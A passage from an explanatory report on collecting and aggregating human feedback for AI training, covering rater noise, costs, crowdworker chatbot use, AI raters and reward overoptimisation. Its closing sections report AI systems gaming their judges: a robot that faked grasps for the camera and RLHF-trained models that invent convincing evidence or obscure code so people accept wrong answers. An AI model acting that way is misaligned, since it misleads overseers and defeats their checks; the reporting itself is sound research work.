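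They proved that the Dawid–Skene method works much better than majority vote when there are a few experts among many guessers. If 10 of 100 raters always know the answer and 90 guess, the majority is wrong about 16% of the time because the guessers sometimes outvote the experts. The Dawid–Skene method can identify the ten experts because they consistently agree with one another, and its error then falls exponentially as the number of experts grows. It needs many answers from each rater to identify them.

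Majority vote can do better than weighting raters by a single accuracy score when expertise varies by subject. In Gao and Zhou's example, half the raters are right 80% of the time on one kind of item and guess on another, and the other half are the reverse. If the first kind is much more common, each rater's score mostly reflects accuracy on it. The first group then gets more weight on the rare items too, where they are only guessing. A dataset that mixed many English conversations with a few in Korean could have this problem if each rater had one accuracy score for both languages.

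Later methods relax some of the assumptions. According to *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (2026), GLAD also estimates each item's difficulty, while MACE treats each answer as either competent or noise, which helps to identify people who are not trying. More detailed models do not always give better answers, and *Knowledge Learning with Crowdsourcing* (2022) reports that Dawid–Skene did worse on quite a few real datasets than a model that only records whether each worker is reliable.

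All these methods assume that a right answer exists, which is risky when the question is about preference. Someone who prefers formal replies, in a group that prefers chatty ones, might match the estimated answers only 30% of the time. The method would then estimate that person's accuracy as 0.3 and treat their vote for A as evidence for B.

### How a prior can replace raters

Oikarinen and colleagues combined ratings in a different way. They were testing short descriptions of what individual neurons in an image-recognition network respond to. If the description is "lizard", the neuron should be active on images of lizards and inactive on others, so they needed to know which images contained lizards. Most things are rare in a large set of images, so with a 13% error rate, false reports of lizards can easily outnumber correct ones.

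They used the same error rate for every rater and added a prior, an estimate of how likely the image was to contain a lizard before anyone looked. With a prior of 1%, one report of a lizard raises the probability only to 6%, though a majority vote would already have accepted it. Two reports raise the probability to 31%, and three raise it to 75%.

The method reached about the same error as the alternatives at a fifth of the cost, but only when the prior came from SigLIP, a model that estimates how well an image matches a text. With the same 1% prior for every image, it did about as well as majority vote. Most of the saving therefore came from adding SigLIP's estimates to the human judgements, and a developer without a similar model for the quality being judged would probably not get it.

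### Another opinion or a new item

A budget of 900 answers can cover 900 items once or 300 items three times. For estimating an average over all items, such as how natural a generator's voices sound, the variance of the error is

(r × variation between items + variation between raters) / total answers

where r is the number of raters per item. Suppose that raters vary four times as much as items do. One opinion per item gives (1 + 4)/900, while three give (3 + 4)/900, which is 40% more. New items win even though the raters are very noisy, because a new item averages out both kinds of variation and a repeat averages out only one. Oikarinen and colleagues found much the same in practice. For most budgets, the best number of raters per image was one with the SigLIP prior and two without it.

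Fitting a model to comparisons is similar, because each answer about one output also provides information about others. Fujii and colleagues did this with 2,000 vowel comparisons, using a new perturbation for each answer.

A second rating is more useful when a particular item matters, such as when an evolutionary search could lose its best candidate or when the item belongs to a test set that will be used to evaluate many later models. Some items also need more than one rater to measure agreement or estimate anyone's accuracy. And if a robot takes ten minutes to produce an item, asking three people about it instead of one may add little to the total cost.

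Not every item needs the same number of ratings. A program can ask two people about each item and ask a third only if they disagree. With raters who are right 70% of the time, this happens in 42% of cases. The result is always the same as a majority vote of three, but it takes an average of 2.42 answers per item instead of three.

### What noisy labels do to training

Random errors weaken the evidence for the better response without reversing it. If 80% of people prefer a response and coin tosses replace half of all the labels, the share of labels favouring it falls to 65%. The better response still leads, but identifying it with 95% confidence takes about 27 labels instead of 5.

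Afsharrad and colleagues deliberately corrupted the labels in a dataset of human comparisons and trained reward models on the result. When they replaced a quarter of the labels with random ones, the reward model did as well on a standard test as one trained on the original labels, and it still learned something useful when they replaced half. They also moved labels one step along the scale, for example from "better" to "slightly better". Even when they moved every label, the score stayed between 0.81 and 0.85, compared with 0.84 for the original labels, because their method learns from the data how raters use the scale.

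Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of the raters in PluriHarms gave harm scores 13 points lower on average than the other half. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of requests. The scale may explain part of the link between consistency and harm scores, since a rater who scores almost everything near 100 has little room to vary. Either way, a developer who filters out inconsistent raters may also change the standard of harm that the model learns. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves reward models.

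Afsharrad and colleagues did not train policies on their corrupted reward models, but the RLHF formula predicts one effect. With β at 0.1 and equal starting probabilities, a fall in support from 80% to 65% cuts a response's odds in the ideal policy from about a million to one to about 490 to one. The policy still gives that response more than 99% of the time, so random noise does it little harm if there is enough data to rank the responses correctly.

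Noise can hurt training when data is limited. In Christiano and colleagues' Atari experiments, human answers were often less useful than error-free simulated ones, and noise may be one reason.

The size of a reward model's mistakes probably affects a policy more than their number, because training favours responses with high scores even when those scores are wrong. Afsharrad and colleagues' method made 282 errors on the same test, compared with 433 for an ordinary Bradley–Terry model, and its average error was 87% smaller. But the two models may use different scales, so the error counts are the safer comparison.

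### When disagreement is a difference of taste

Suppose that 60% of people always prefer brief answers and 40% always prefer detailed ones. A reward model fitted to their pooled comparisons scores brief answers 0.41 higher. It would give the same scores if everyone were identical and chose the brief answer 60% of the time. With β at 0.1 and equal starting probabilities, the ideal policy then gives brief answers 98% of the time, so the 40% who prefer detailed answers rarely get them. Researchers can detect the split only if the dataset records who made each comparison.

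*Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites PRISM, whose 1,500 participants came from 75 countries, as evidence that preferences about chatbots depend on the person and the context. Expertise does not always remove these differences. According to *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), mental-health experts who disagreed about the safety of AI responses were applying different clinical philosophies, and averaging their scores could not resolve the disagreement. The paper also cites DICES, a dataset in which raters' demographics predicted much of the disagreement about safety.

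Dropping contested items, as Wang and colleagues did, removes both mistakes and differences of taste. A milder alternative is to train on the share of votes for each answer instead of the majority's choice. This preserves disagreement, but with three raters the only possible shares are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, so a single careless vote looks like a substantial minority.

Personalisation gives each person, or each type of person, a separate reward model. It can satisfy both groups in the example, but every model needs its own data. With only a few answers per person, a program can't distinguish an unusual taste from occasional mistakes. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should check whether people have stable preferences before personalising.

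If everyone has to share one policy, the developer can choose a different rule for combining the groups' preferences. MaxMin-RLHF maximises the reward of the worst-off group. Suppose that a brief answer is worth 1 to a 60% majority and 0 to the minority, a detailed one is the reverse, and a brief answer followed by optional details is worth 0.55 to both. The ordinary average favours the brief answer, at 0.60 to 0.55. MaxMin-RLHF chooses the compromise, so the majority loses 0.45 and the minority gains 0.55. However, a very small group, or one whose answers are mostly noise, can decide the outcome, and someone has to define the groups. *Hidden Consensus* adds that methods designed for diverse preferences can still select a single response when several were acceptable.

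### Screening, test questions and pay

Preventing bad answers is usually easier than correcting for them. In *HYPE*, Zhou, Gordon and colleagues (2019) asked people to tell real photographs from generated ones. To qualify, workers had to classify 100 images and get at least 65% of both the real and the fake ones right. Someone guessing would pass about one time in a thousand. Workers who qualified earned two cents for each correct answer, or around $12 an hour. With 30 workers per generator, the scores were stable enough to separate most of the generators tested.

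Paying for correct answers worked because the researchers knew which images were real. Preferences have no known correct answers, and paying people to agree with the majority would teach them to guess what others like. Wang and colleagues instead required a relevant degree for raters of science questions and software engineering experience for raters of code. All raters had to explain each choice in a sentence or two, which makes careless clicking slower and easier to spot.

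*Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus* (2025) describes paying Mechanical Turk workers one cent per comparison. Each comparison required workers to read a question and two answers, then weigh helpfulness against length. To earn $12 an hour, a worker would have had to complete each comparison in three seconds.

Some screening depends on the medium. For sound, *Reproducible Subjective Evaluation* (Morrison, Tang and colleagues, 2022) recommends checking that participants have headphones and a quiet room. It also advises shuffling the items, so that practice and fatigue do not always affect the same ones, and playing a very good and a very bad example at the start, because newcomers have nothing to compare the first item with. Raters' standards can also drift over weeks of work, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends regular calibration tasks and audits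 to detect this.

### Answers written by language models

Workers can now also have a chatbot answer for them. Veselovsky and colleagues estimated in 2023 that 33–46% of Mechanical Turk workers used a language model when asked to summarise a text. Chatbots summarise well, so the estimate is weak evidence about other kinds of work.

Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a short survey about drones in mid-2025 and recorded participants' typing and pasting. They flagged people who repeatedly pasted in text from elsewhere or admitted to using AI. These made up 8% of participants on Prolific, a platform popular with academics, and 84% on Mechanical Turk. Every participant had an approval rate above 98%, so requiring a high approval rate did not screen these people out. The method can't prove that anyone used a chatbot, but the flagged answers had a recognisable style. When asked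 whom they would like to have dinner with, 16 of the 46 flagged people named a scientist, often Alan Turing, while one unflagged participant did.

Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk reduced suspected AI use, but it remained above 27%, and 29% of the responses given with copy and paste blocked were useless, such as "yes" in reply to an open question. On Prolific, suspected use fell to zero among 50 people who were only asked not to use AI.

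The largest study so far found much less use. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, obtained the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers and matched them to 712,930 submissions from December 2022 to February 2026. Although 68% of the workers had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, it contributed to only 1% of submissions, with no detectable rise over the period. The true rate across Prolific could be higher, because the study missed other chatbots, or lower, because it included only people who used ChatGPT every week.

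For training data, it matters which types of answer workers get help with, as well as how often they get help. About half of the assisted submissions included choices, ratings or other short answers, which Prolific's detector does not check, and 55% involved opinions or other personal judgements. When several workers consult the same chatbot about a comparison, their votes are no longer independent, and the chatbot's preference is counted several times. Xu and Malkin found that the open answers they flagged were more similar to one another than the rest were.

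Workers currently have little reason to stop using AI. Researchers paid for 99.6% of the assisted submissions, including all 60 that were known to break a ban on AI and had a recorded payment decision. But 21 of the 408 workers produced 64% of the assisted work, and excluding them would cut the rate of assisted submissions from 1% to 0.4%. Sehgal and colleagues therefore recommend tracking each worker's record across many studies, as well as checking individual answers.

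## The cost of human judgements and what can replace them

Screening raters and asking several of them the same question both improve the data, and both raise its price. The bill for a set of comparisons is roughly

cost = comparisons × raters per comparison × time per answer × hourly pay + platform fees + management

Suppose a team needs 2,000 comparisons, as many as the vowel experiment used, with five raters for each. If each answer takes 10 seconds and raters earn $15 an hour, the work takes about 28 hours and costs $417 before fees. Going from 2 adjustable values to 100 would raise the cost to about $21,000 if the number of queries grows in proportion to the number of values. The cost would exceed $1 million if queries grow with the square of that number, as in Shamir's law for the hardest objectives.

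Practised raters can realistically judge a short item in ten seconds. Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, paid six people to label German TikTok comments for hostility towards immigrants. The paid time averaged 24 seconds per comment in the qualifying test, 18 in a pilot and just under 10 in the main round. Longer or more technical material costs far more. An expert on $150 an hour who needs ten minutes to compare two medical answers costs $25 per comparison, 600 times as much as one answer in the first example.

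Training also has to pause while raters respond. According to Prolific's *Get expert human feedback, fast*, researchers can start receiving responses within hours. If each round took two hours, the four rounds of the vowel experiment would take eight hours. The online method of Asghari and colleagues updates after every 64 answers, so collecting 20,000 would take just over 300 rounds, or about 26 days at the same pace. Developers who buy preference data from a contractor wait longer. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes deliveries in weekly batches, and at one round a week those 300 rounds would take six years. In practice, such a buyer gets perhaps six rounds, with thousands of answers in each.

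### Prices and pay in 2026

Prolific requires researchers to pay at least $8 an hour and recommends at least $12. Prolific's *What is your pricing?* lists an additional fee of about 43% for companies and 33% for universities and non-profits. At $12 an hour, a 10-second comparison costs a company about 4.8 cents, including the fee.

Prolific checks the minimum against the median time participants actually take, so a researcher can't meet it by underestimating the length of a task. But if the median participant earns exactly $8 an hour, the slower half earn less. The company acknowledges that some studies still underpay. Researchers also pay nothing for participants who withdraw or run out of time.

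Amazon's older marketplace, Mechanical Turk, closed permanently on 30 September 2026, according to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Mechanical Turk is no longer available* (2026). Krista Pawloski, an organiser with the workers' group Turkopticon, said in TechRadar's *AWS is shutting down Mechanical Turk* that some people still did the work full time and were worried. Amazon responded that it remained committed to serving its customers well.

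Much of the demand has moved to specialists because, as *Feeding the machine* points out, judging medical advice takes medical training. Companies such as Mercor recruit these experts and sell their work to AI developers. According to AI Productivity, a technology website, Mercor pays a dermatologist up to $250 an hour, a poet $150 and a social media marketer $45. The site also reports that workers on a project for Meta earned $21 an hour until Mercor cut their pay to $16 in late 2025, and that Mercor pays more than $1.5 million a day in total to over 30,000 contractors. These figures are second-hand, but if they are right, the average contractor receives about $50 a day, little more than the marketer earns in an hour.

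Managing the work can be a large part of the cost. Lambert treats a six-week contract worth about $500,000 as a small one. The buyer has to write detailed instructions that cover awkward cases, book mathematicians or programmers weeks ahead, and have its training and testing systems ready before the first delivery. The early batches are used partly to calibrate the raters, and the buyer usually discards more of them than of later batches. If a quarter of the answers are unusable, each usable one costs a third more. Lambert also reports that some suppliers delivered what they had agreed only after the customer threatened legal or financial action.

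### Human data compared with computing

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues calculated that training an agent on an Atari game cost more in labour than in computing. *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, by Zhu and Kang, makes a similar comparison for the whole industry in 2024. It estimates that the main labelling companies' combined revenue was about 3.1 times the cost of computing for that year's leading models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1.

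The result depends heavily on what counts as computing. Zhu and Kang include only the final training run of each model, not earlier research or the construction of data centres. The Decoder reports that OpenAI alone planned to spend $32 billion on training models in 2026. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* reports that Mercor's gross revenue was $614 million in the first half of that year, about 91% of it from the makers of AI models. If the second half matches the first, OpenAI's training budget is about 26 times Mercor's revenue for the year. Human data can cost more than the final training run and still probably be a small part of a large laboratory's spending.

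The balance is different for a small team that starts from an existing model. The SkyRL-SQL project spent $360 on computing and used 600 annotated examples to train a model to write database queries. Zhu and Kang estimate that the examples would cost about $60,000, assuming $100 each. Even at $10 each, they would cost about 17 times as much as the computing, so a small team has a strong reason to look for cheaper labels.

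### How an AI rater works

An AI rater is usually a general language model with a prompt that explains the task. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes AI raters that received the same guidelines as the human raters, except for passages that did not apply to AI. The prompt also contained up to eight pairs of responses with human judgements, followed by the new pair to be judged.

Another approach breaks the judgement into smaller ones. In *Rich Insights from Cheap Signals*, Maia Polo, Nematzadeh and colleagues (2026) had a model write a checklist of what a good answer to each prompt should contain. The model then marked each item present or absent, and the score was the share of items present. A developer can also train an AI rater on human judgements. A reward model is one such rater, which returns only a number.

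The wording of the question can change the results as much as the choice of model. Hakimi and colleagues first asked people whether a comment was hostile to immigrants, and agreement was very low (a Fleiss's kappa of 0.175). They then split this into two questions, whether the comment refers to immigrants or immigration policy and whether it portrays these groups negatively. GPT-5.2 flagged 30.2% of about 26,000 comments as hostile when given the single question, and 21.8% when given the two. The single question had made the model flag too many comments. In a sample chosen so that the single-question version had flagged about 40% of the comments, people flagged only about 22% of those in the test set.

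Labelling all 26,000 comments with GPT-5.2 cost $28, or about a tenth of a cent each. The human labels cost 8.3 cents per comment on average, nearly 80 times as much.

### Agreement with people

An AI rater's agreement with people is hard to interpret without knowing how often people agree with one another. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) reports both rates for the yes-or-no question of whether a chatbot's response broke a particular rule. The AI rater agreed with individual people 86.7% of the time, and people agreed with one another 88.9% of the time. On this task, replacing one person with the AI rater would hardly have changed how often raters disagreed.

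Preferences are harder for AI raters to judge. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), which tests AI agents for caregiving, an AI rater matched the majority of three people on 81.3% of 400 comparisons. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), the best AI rater matched the majority of three experts 75.3% of the time. A vote among three AI raters matched it 69.2% of the time, but 100 samples are too few to show which was more accurate. Both studies compare the AI with a majority, which is easier to match than a single person, so their results are not directly comparable with the 88.9%.

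The average can also hide a one-sided error. The raters in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* also checked whether each piece of work met specific criteria. The AI raters agreed with the experts 89–98% of the time when the experts found that a criterion was not met, but only 22–49% of the time when the experts found that it was. A developer who used the AI raters to select good work would therefore reject much of what experts accept.

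Some differences between human and AI raters are matters of style. *DSArena* (2026) compared people with three AI raters on 500 pairs of reports by data-analysis agents. People chose the report with more figures 69.7% of the time, while the AI raters did so 56.7% of the time on average. People also favoured faster agents more than the AI raters did, while the AI raters more often favoured agents that had used more tools and produced more files. The two groups' overall rankings of the agents matched only loosely.

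AI raters can also favour things that people do not. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared answers in plain prose with answers in markdown, a simple code for headings, lists and bold type. Four of the five AI raters chose markdown 17 to 40 percentage points more often than people did. The human comparison used only 30 pairs, which leaves a margin of error of up to about 18 points either way, so the larger gaps are convincing but the smallest is not. Asking the same model again would not remove these errors, because they are systematic.

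### Training on human and AI labels

Even when AI labels agree closely with human labels, a model trained on them may not work well, so the better test is to train a model on each kind of label and compare the results. The early evidence concerned only the labels themselves. In 2023, Gilardi and colleagues used trained annotators' labels as the standard and found that ChatGPT labelled several kinds of text more accurately than crowd workers, at about one-thirtieth of the cost.

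Hakimi and colleagues trained small classifiers to detect hostile comments, using either human or AI labels, and tested them on about 1,020 comments that several people had labelled. The classifiers trained on 24,774 labels from GPT-5.2 did considerably better than those trained on 3,800 human labels. The human labels cost $316 and the AI labels about $34, including the cost of first using another model to remove off-topic comments. Labels from Qwen3.5, a model whose weights are free to download, worked at least as well as the human ones.

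The best classifiers had more than six times as many labels as those trained on human judgements, so the result does not show that one AI label is worth as much as one human label. The advantage also appeared only with the two-question prompt, not the single question. GPT-5.2's labels gave about the same balance of false alarms and missed cases as human labels. The other versions led to too many false alarms on comments about border control and competition for jobs and resources, which may be criticism of policy rather than hostility to immigrants.

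The experiment is only indirect evidence about RLHF, because whether a comment is hostile doesn't depend on the classifier, while a language model produces new responses to judge as it learns. Many teams that can't afford human preferences already train on AI feedback, according to Lambert, but the mixture of human and AI preferences used to train the latest commercial models is not public.

### Choosing which items people see

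Researchers can also use a cheaper model to decide where human answers are most useful. To test descriptions of neurons, Oikarinen and colleagues wanted to measure how closely a neuron's activity followed the presence of, for example, lizards across a whole set of images. Asking three people about every image would have cost about $600 per description. A small random sample would have cost less but might have contained no lizards.

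Their program instead favoured images on which the neuron was unusually active and which the model SigLIP thought likely to contain a lizard. It then corrected for this choice by giving each answer the weight

chance of selection at random / actual chance of selection

so an image that was ten times as likely to appear counted for a tenth as much. This reached about the same accuracy with one-thirtieth of the labels. Together with the savings from combining ratings with a prior, it reduced the estimated cost of the full study from $108,000 to $720.

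The correction works on average, but it can make individual estimates unstable. If SigLIP fails to detect lizards in dark photographs, the program will seldom select such a photograph, and when it does, that one answer will get a very large weight. Oikarinen and colleagues limit the problem by giving every image at least a small chance of selection. They found that where no model like SigLIP exists, choosing images by the neuron's activity alone still did better than choosing at random.

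Careful selection helped much less with TikTok comments. Hakimi and colleagues tried four ways of choosing the most informative comments to label, and none was reliably better than random choice. Their pool already consisted of comments about immigration, so relevant examples were common, whereas lizards were rare among the images.

A simpler rule would send people only the items on which several AI raters disagree. This saves money when the raters make different mistakes, but it misses the mistakes they share. For example, if every AI rater prefers markdown, they will agree on pairs where only one answer uses it, and no person will see those pairs. Also sending people a random sample of the items on which the raters agree would reveal the problem.

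### Correcting many AI ratings with a few human ones

Maia Polo and colleagues collect a large number of AI ratings and use a few human ones to learn how the two differ. Their aim is to estimate how good people would find each model's response to each prompt. They assume that a rater's opinion of a response depends on a small number of hidden skills:

quality = sum over skills of (model's ability × prompt's demand × rater's sensitivity)

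Suppose an image generator needs two skills, drawing legible text and drawing the right number of objects, and a prompt demands both equally. Generator A has abilities of 2 and 0.5, and generator B has 0.5 and 2. An AI rater with sensitivities of 1.5 for text and 0.3 for counting scores A at 3.15 and B at 1.35. People with sensitivities of 0.5 and 1.5 score A at 1.75 and B at 3.25, so they prefer B. The AI rater ranks the generators in the wrong order, but its ratings still contain information about each generator's abilities.

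The method first estimates the abilities, the demands and the AI raters' sensitivities from the AI ratings alone. It then holds the abilities and demands fixed and uses the human labels to estimate only people's sensitivities and the dividing lines between their grades. Maia Polo and colleagues used ten skills, so they had to estimate only ten sensitivities and a few dividing lines from the human labels, however many prompts there were. This is a form of tensor factorisation, which breaks a large table with three dimensions (here models, prompts and raters) into small lists of numbers.

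They tested it on three existing collections of human judgements, two of text and one of images. It predicted unseen human judgements better than methods that used only human labels. With a tenth of the human labels, it could still identify which models were better at particular kinds of task. In one of the text collections, that tenth was less than one human label for every two prompts.

The method can't recover a preference that the AI ratings don't reflect at all. In simulations, AI raters with a common bias were still useful if they differed in other ways, but the estimates got worse when the raters were nearly identical and their ratings differed from people's. The margins of error can also be too narrow. In simulations with 500 human labels spread over 500 prompts, the 95% margins contained the true value only 85–92% of the time. A slower calculation that repeats both stages on simulated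 data corrected this and gave margins about a fifth wider. The experiments evaluated finished models, and Maia Polo and colleagues leave using these estimates as rewards in RLHF to future work.

### Simulated crowds

A simulated crowd tries to reproduce the whole spread of human answers, including the disagreements. Asking a language model the same question many times does this badly, because its answers vary much less than people's do. Lin, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *CrowdLLM*, add the missing variety with a second, much smaller network. Each simulated person's answer is

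language model's answer + personal bias + random noise

The language model's answer is the same for everyone. The small network produces the personal bias from the question and an invented profile of a person's age, gender, race, education and occupation. Training on real answers adjusts only the small network.

When simulated people rated how offensive some texts were, their average rating differed from the real average by 0.45 points. The error was 0.86 for the language model alone and 0.65 when it played a different character for each answer. Training on about 100 real responses, 1% of those available, came close to the result from using all of them. At 5 cents a judgement, 100 responses would cost $5. Adding more simulated people helped only if their profiles differed.

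CrowdLLM's gains were uneven. For ratings of question difficulty, its error was 0.65, compared with 0.68 for the best method that used the language model alone. When Lin and colleagues combined the offensiveness ratings by the Dawid–Skene method instead of averaging them, CrowdLLM did worse than the language model playing characters, with an error of 1.00 compared with 0.69. One possible reason is that the Dawid–Skene method assumes independent errors, but the simulated people's errors are not independent because they all start from the same answer.

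In a test based on a vote in Zurich, where each voter chose five of 24 public projects, the language model concentrated its votes on a few projects and was further from the real result than random voting. CrowdLLM did slightly better than random voting, with an average error of 4 votes per project compared with 5.

The rating tests also held back some of the workers rather than some of the texts, so the program could learn from other workers' ratings of the same texts. In a separate test on products it had not seen in training, the program predicted the average ratings of beauty products to within 0.21 points, compared with 0.87 for the language model playing characters. Simulations by Lin and colleagues suggest that the quality of the original human answers limits how good the simulated crowd can become. A simulated crowd can extend a small survey, but if the real raters misunderstood the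 question, the simulated ratings will repeat the error.

### The work that people still do

All these savings depend on some human answers. Hakimi and colleagues replaced the training labels with AI ones, but people wrote the guidelines, and other people labelled the comments used to decide which classifier was best. An expert also checked 120 of the comments that several people had labelled, without seeing the crowd's labels. The expert agreed with the majority on 88.3% of them, and on 96.3% of those where the crowd was unanimous.

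People are also needed to check an AI rater, but this costs little compared with having them label a whole dataset. If the rater agrees with people about 80% of the time, 250 items are enough to measure the agreement rate to within five percentage points. With three people per item, a minute for each answer and pay of $12 an hour, the check would cost a company about $214, including Prolific's fee. Each additional check on a single language or subject would cost about the same, but could reveal weaknesses that the overall average hides.

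If a program can test quality directly, as when code comes with tests, Maia Polo and colleagues advise using the program instead of any rater. This leaves people with the judgements that no program can verify and with tasks at the limit of what the models can do. Lambert names such tasks as one of the main remaining uses of human data, along with writing the prompts that determine which subjects a model is trained on. Listeners also remain the standard for how natural a voice sounds, however well an AI rater predicts their answers.

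## When training exploits raters' mistakes

A human check of 250 items can show how often an AI rater agrees with people about ordinary outputs. But training favours the outputs that score highest, so it selects outputs the judge has overrated along with good ones. This happens whether the judge is a person, an AI rater or a reward model fitted to people's choices.

### Why the winner is overrated

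Suppose a program generates 100 outputs, and a judge's score for each one is its true quality plus an error. Quality and error are independent and follow bell curves, each with a standard deviation of 1, so the scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a bell curve is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the top-scoring output scores about 3.5 units above average. Because quality and error vary equally, each accounts for half of this lead on average. The top-scoring output is therefore only about 1.8 units better than the average output, while the best of the 100 is about 2.5 units better.

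Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule. The share of the winner's lead that is real is

variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

If four raters with independent errors judge each output, their average has a quarter of the error variance. The share of the winner's lead that reflects true quality rises from 50% to 80%, and its true quality is 2.2 units above average. Choosing from more outputs also helps. With one rater and 10,000 outputs, the winner scores 5.4 units above average, and its true quality is 2.7 units above average. Errors of this kind make selection less effective, but stricter selection still improves true quality.

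### How quality can fall as scores rise

Mistakes that raters share about unusual outputs can do more damage. Suppose raters judge ordinary outputs perfectly, but one output in 1,000 contains a trick that fools all of them, such as an invented statistic. These outputs score 6, although their true quality is −3.

| Outputs to choose from | Chance that the winner contains the trick | Winner's average score | Winner's average true quality |
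|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 10% | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 5.0 | −0.7 |

The score keeps rising, but true quality peaks and then falls below that of an output picked at random. Extra raters would not help, because they would all give the trick a 6. A check of 250 random outputs would probably miss the problem too, since there is a 78% chance that none of them would contain the trick.

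OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that Christiano and colleagues trained on human comparisons to grasp objects. Instead, it learned to hold its hand in front of the object, which looked like a firm grip from the camera's angle. The raters all saw the same flat picture, so they had little chance of noticing. The researchers solved this problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped raters judge depth.

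### Measuring overoptimisation

Finding the point at which quality starts to fall would take a very large number of human judgements. In 2022, Gao and colleagues therefore replaced people with a reward model with 6 billion weights and treated its scores as true quality. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion weights, on up to 90,000 of these labels. Finally, they optimised language models against the smaller reward models and measured the results with the large one.

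They optimised either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n responses and the program keeps the one with the highest score. For both methods, they measured how far the responses had moved from the starting model's by d = √K, where K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Choosing the best of 100 responses gives a K of 3.6 and a d of 1.9.

True quality first rose and then fell while the smaller reward model's score went on rising. The curves for true quality were close to

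best-of-n: d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × log d)

where α describes the benefit of optimisation and β how strongly the reward model's errors reduce it. According to these formulas, the whole improvement has disappeared by twice the distance of the peak for best-of-n, and by about 2.7 times that distance for reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using results for up to 1,000 responses, then tested it successfully on up to 60,000.

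Larger reward models had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped, but training four times on the same ones did not. A larger language model gained less from the optimisation than a smaller one, and the quality of both peaked at about the same distance.

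Because the large reward model was right by definition, the experiment measured only the errors that smaller models made in copying it. Human raters' mistakes would add to these. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found, using GPT-4's judgements to measure quality, that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train no separate reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues did not find an explicit law for the number of comparisons, which a developer would need when deciding how much human data to buy.

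### Forecasting the human gain

Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, try to predict the first part of such a curve before any training takes place. Their method needs a set of outputs that at least two people have rated. One person's ratings, or the scores of an AI rater, serve as the judge, and the other human ratings measure quality. The program calculates how average quality would change if high-scoring outputs became more common, and summarises the result as

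gain ≈ A × √K + B × K

A depends on how closely the judge's scores follow quality overall. B corrects for how this relationship changes as high-scoring outputs get more weight, and a negative B means the gain is starting to level off. Since √K is Gao and colleagues' d, the formula has the same shape as their curve for best-of-n.

The researchers tested the method on existing ratings of summaries, translations and stories. They estimated A and B from 30% of the items and predicted the gain on the rest. For summaries, the average gain at a K of 0.10 was 0.215 rating points. The predictions missed the true gain by an average of 0.017 points, compared with 0.031 when they used only A. For stories, adding B made no clear difference.

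The benefit of B depends on careful ratings. When Choi and colleagues added random noise to the ratings of summaries, the benefit disappeared once the noise reached one standard deviation of the experts' ratings, or half a standard deviation of the crowd workers' ratings.

The tested range is also narrow, with a K of at most 0.10. Choosing the better of just two outputs usually gives a K of about 0.19, so the method cannot predict where quality will start to fall. In a small test with DPO, which trains a language model directly on preferences, the gain was only about half what ideal reweighting would have achieved at the same distance. A second reward model, rather than people, measured that gain.

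### Wrong answers that convince people

A fall in quality does less harm if people notice it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people notice. The researchers trained one language model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. For the stories, they used two reward models in turn, one trained on judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbot replies. For the programs, the reward depended on passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because people in a pilot study had usually checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

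The researchers knew the right answers, so they could compare them with people's verdicts. They recruited 35 people with experience of reading and question-answering, who had three minutes per answer, and 10 students with programming experience, who had ten minutes per program. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts. After training, people approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the outputs, but hardly any more of them were correct. People also accepted more of the wrong ones:

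| Task and reward | Wrong outputs accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, specialised reward model | 41% | 65% |
| Stories, general reward model | 47% | 70% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 30% | 48% |

After training, the question-answering model invented more convincing evidence for its wrong answers and contradicted itself less. The programming model wrote programs that were harder to read, so people relied more on their own tests, which the wrong programs often passed.

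Chandna, Fluri and Carroll checked the code and report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* (ICLR Blogposts) that it had cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models were not given the stories at all, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. When the critics repeated the experiment for the general reward model with full stories, a newer language model and some smaller changes, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original it had stayed near 50%.

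They did not repeat the human tests or retrain the programming model, although the program had also cut short about a third of the programming problems. Wen and colleagues' results still show that people can become worse at spotting errors when a model learns to satisfy a judge who cannot check its answers. The results are weak evidence that this also happens when the judge has the information needed to check the answers and the model can earn a higher reward by being right.

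### When users supply the reward

Developers can also train a model on free feedback from users, who click on a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. A model's input usually contains nothing about the paid rater who will judge the response, but users reveal a good deal about themselves in conversation. Training on this feedback can therefore produce different behaviour for different users.

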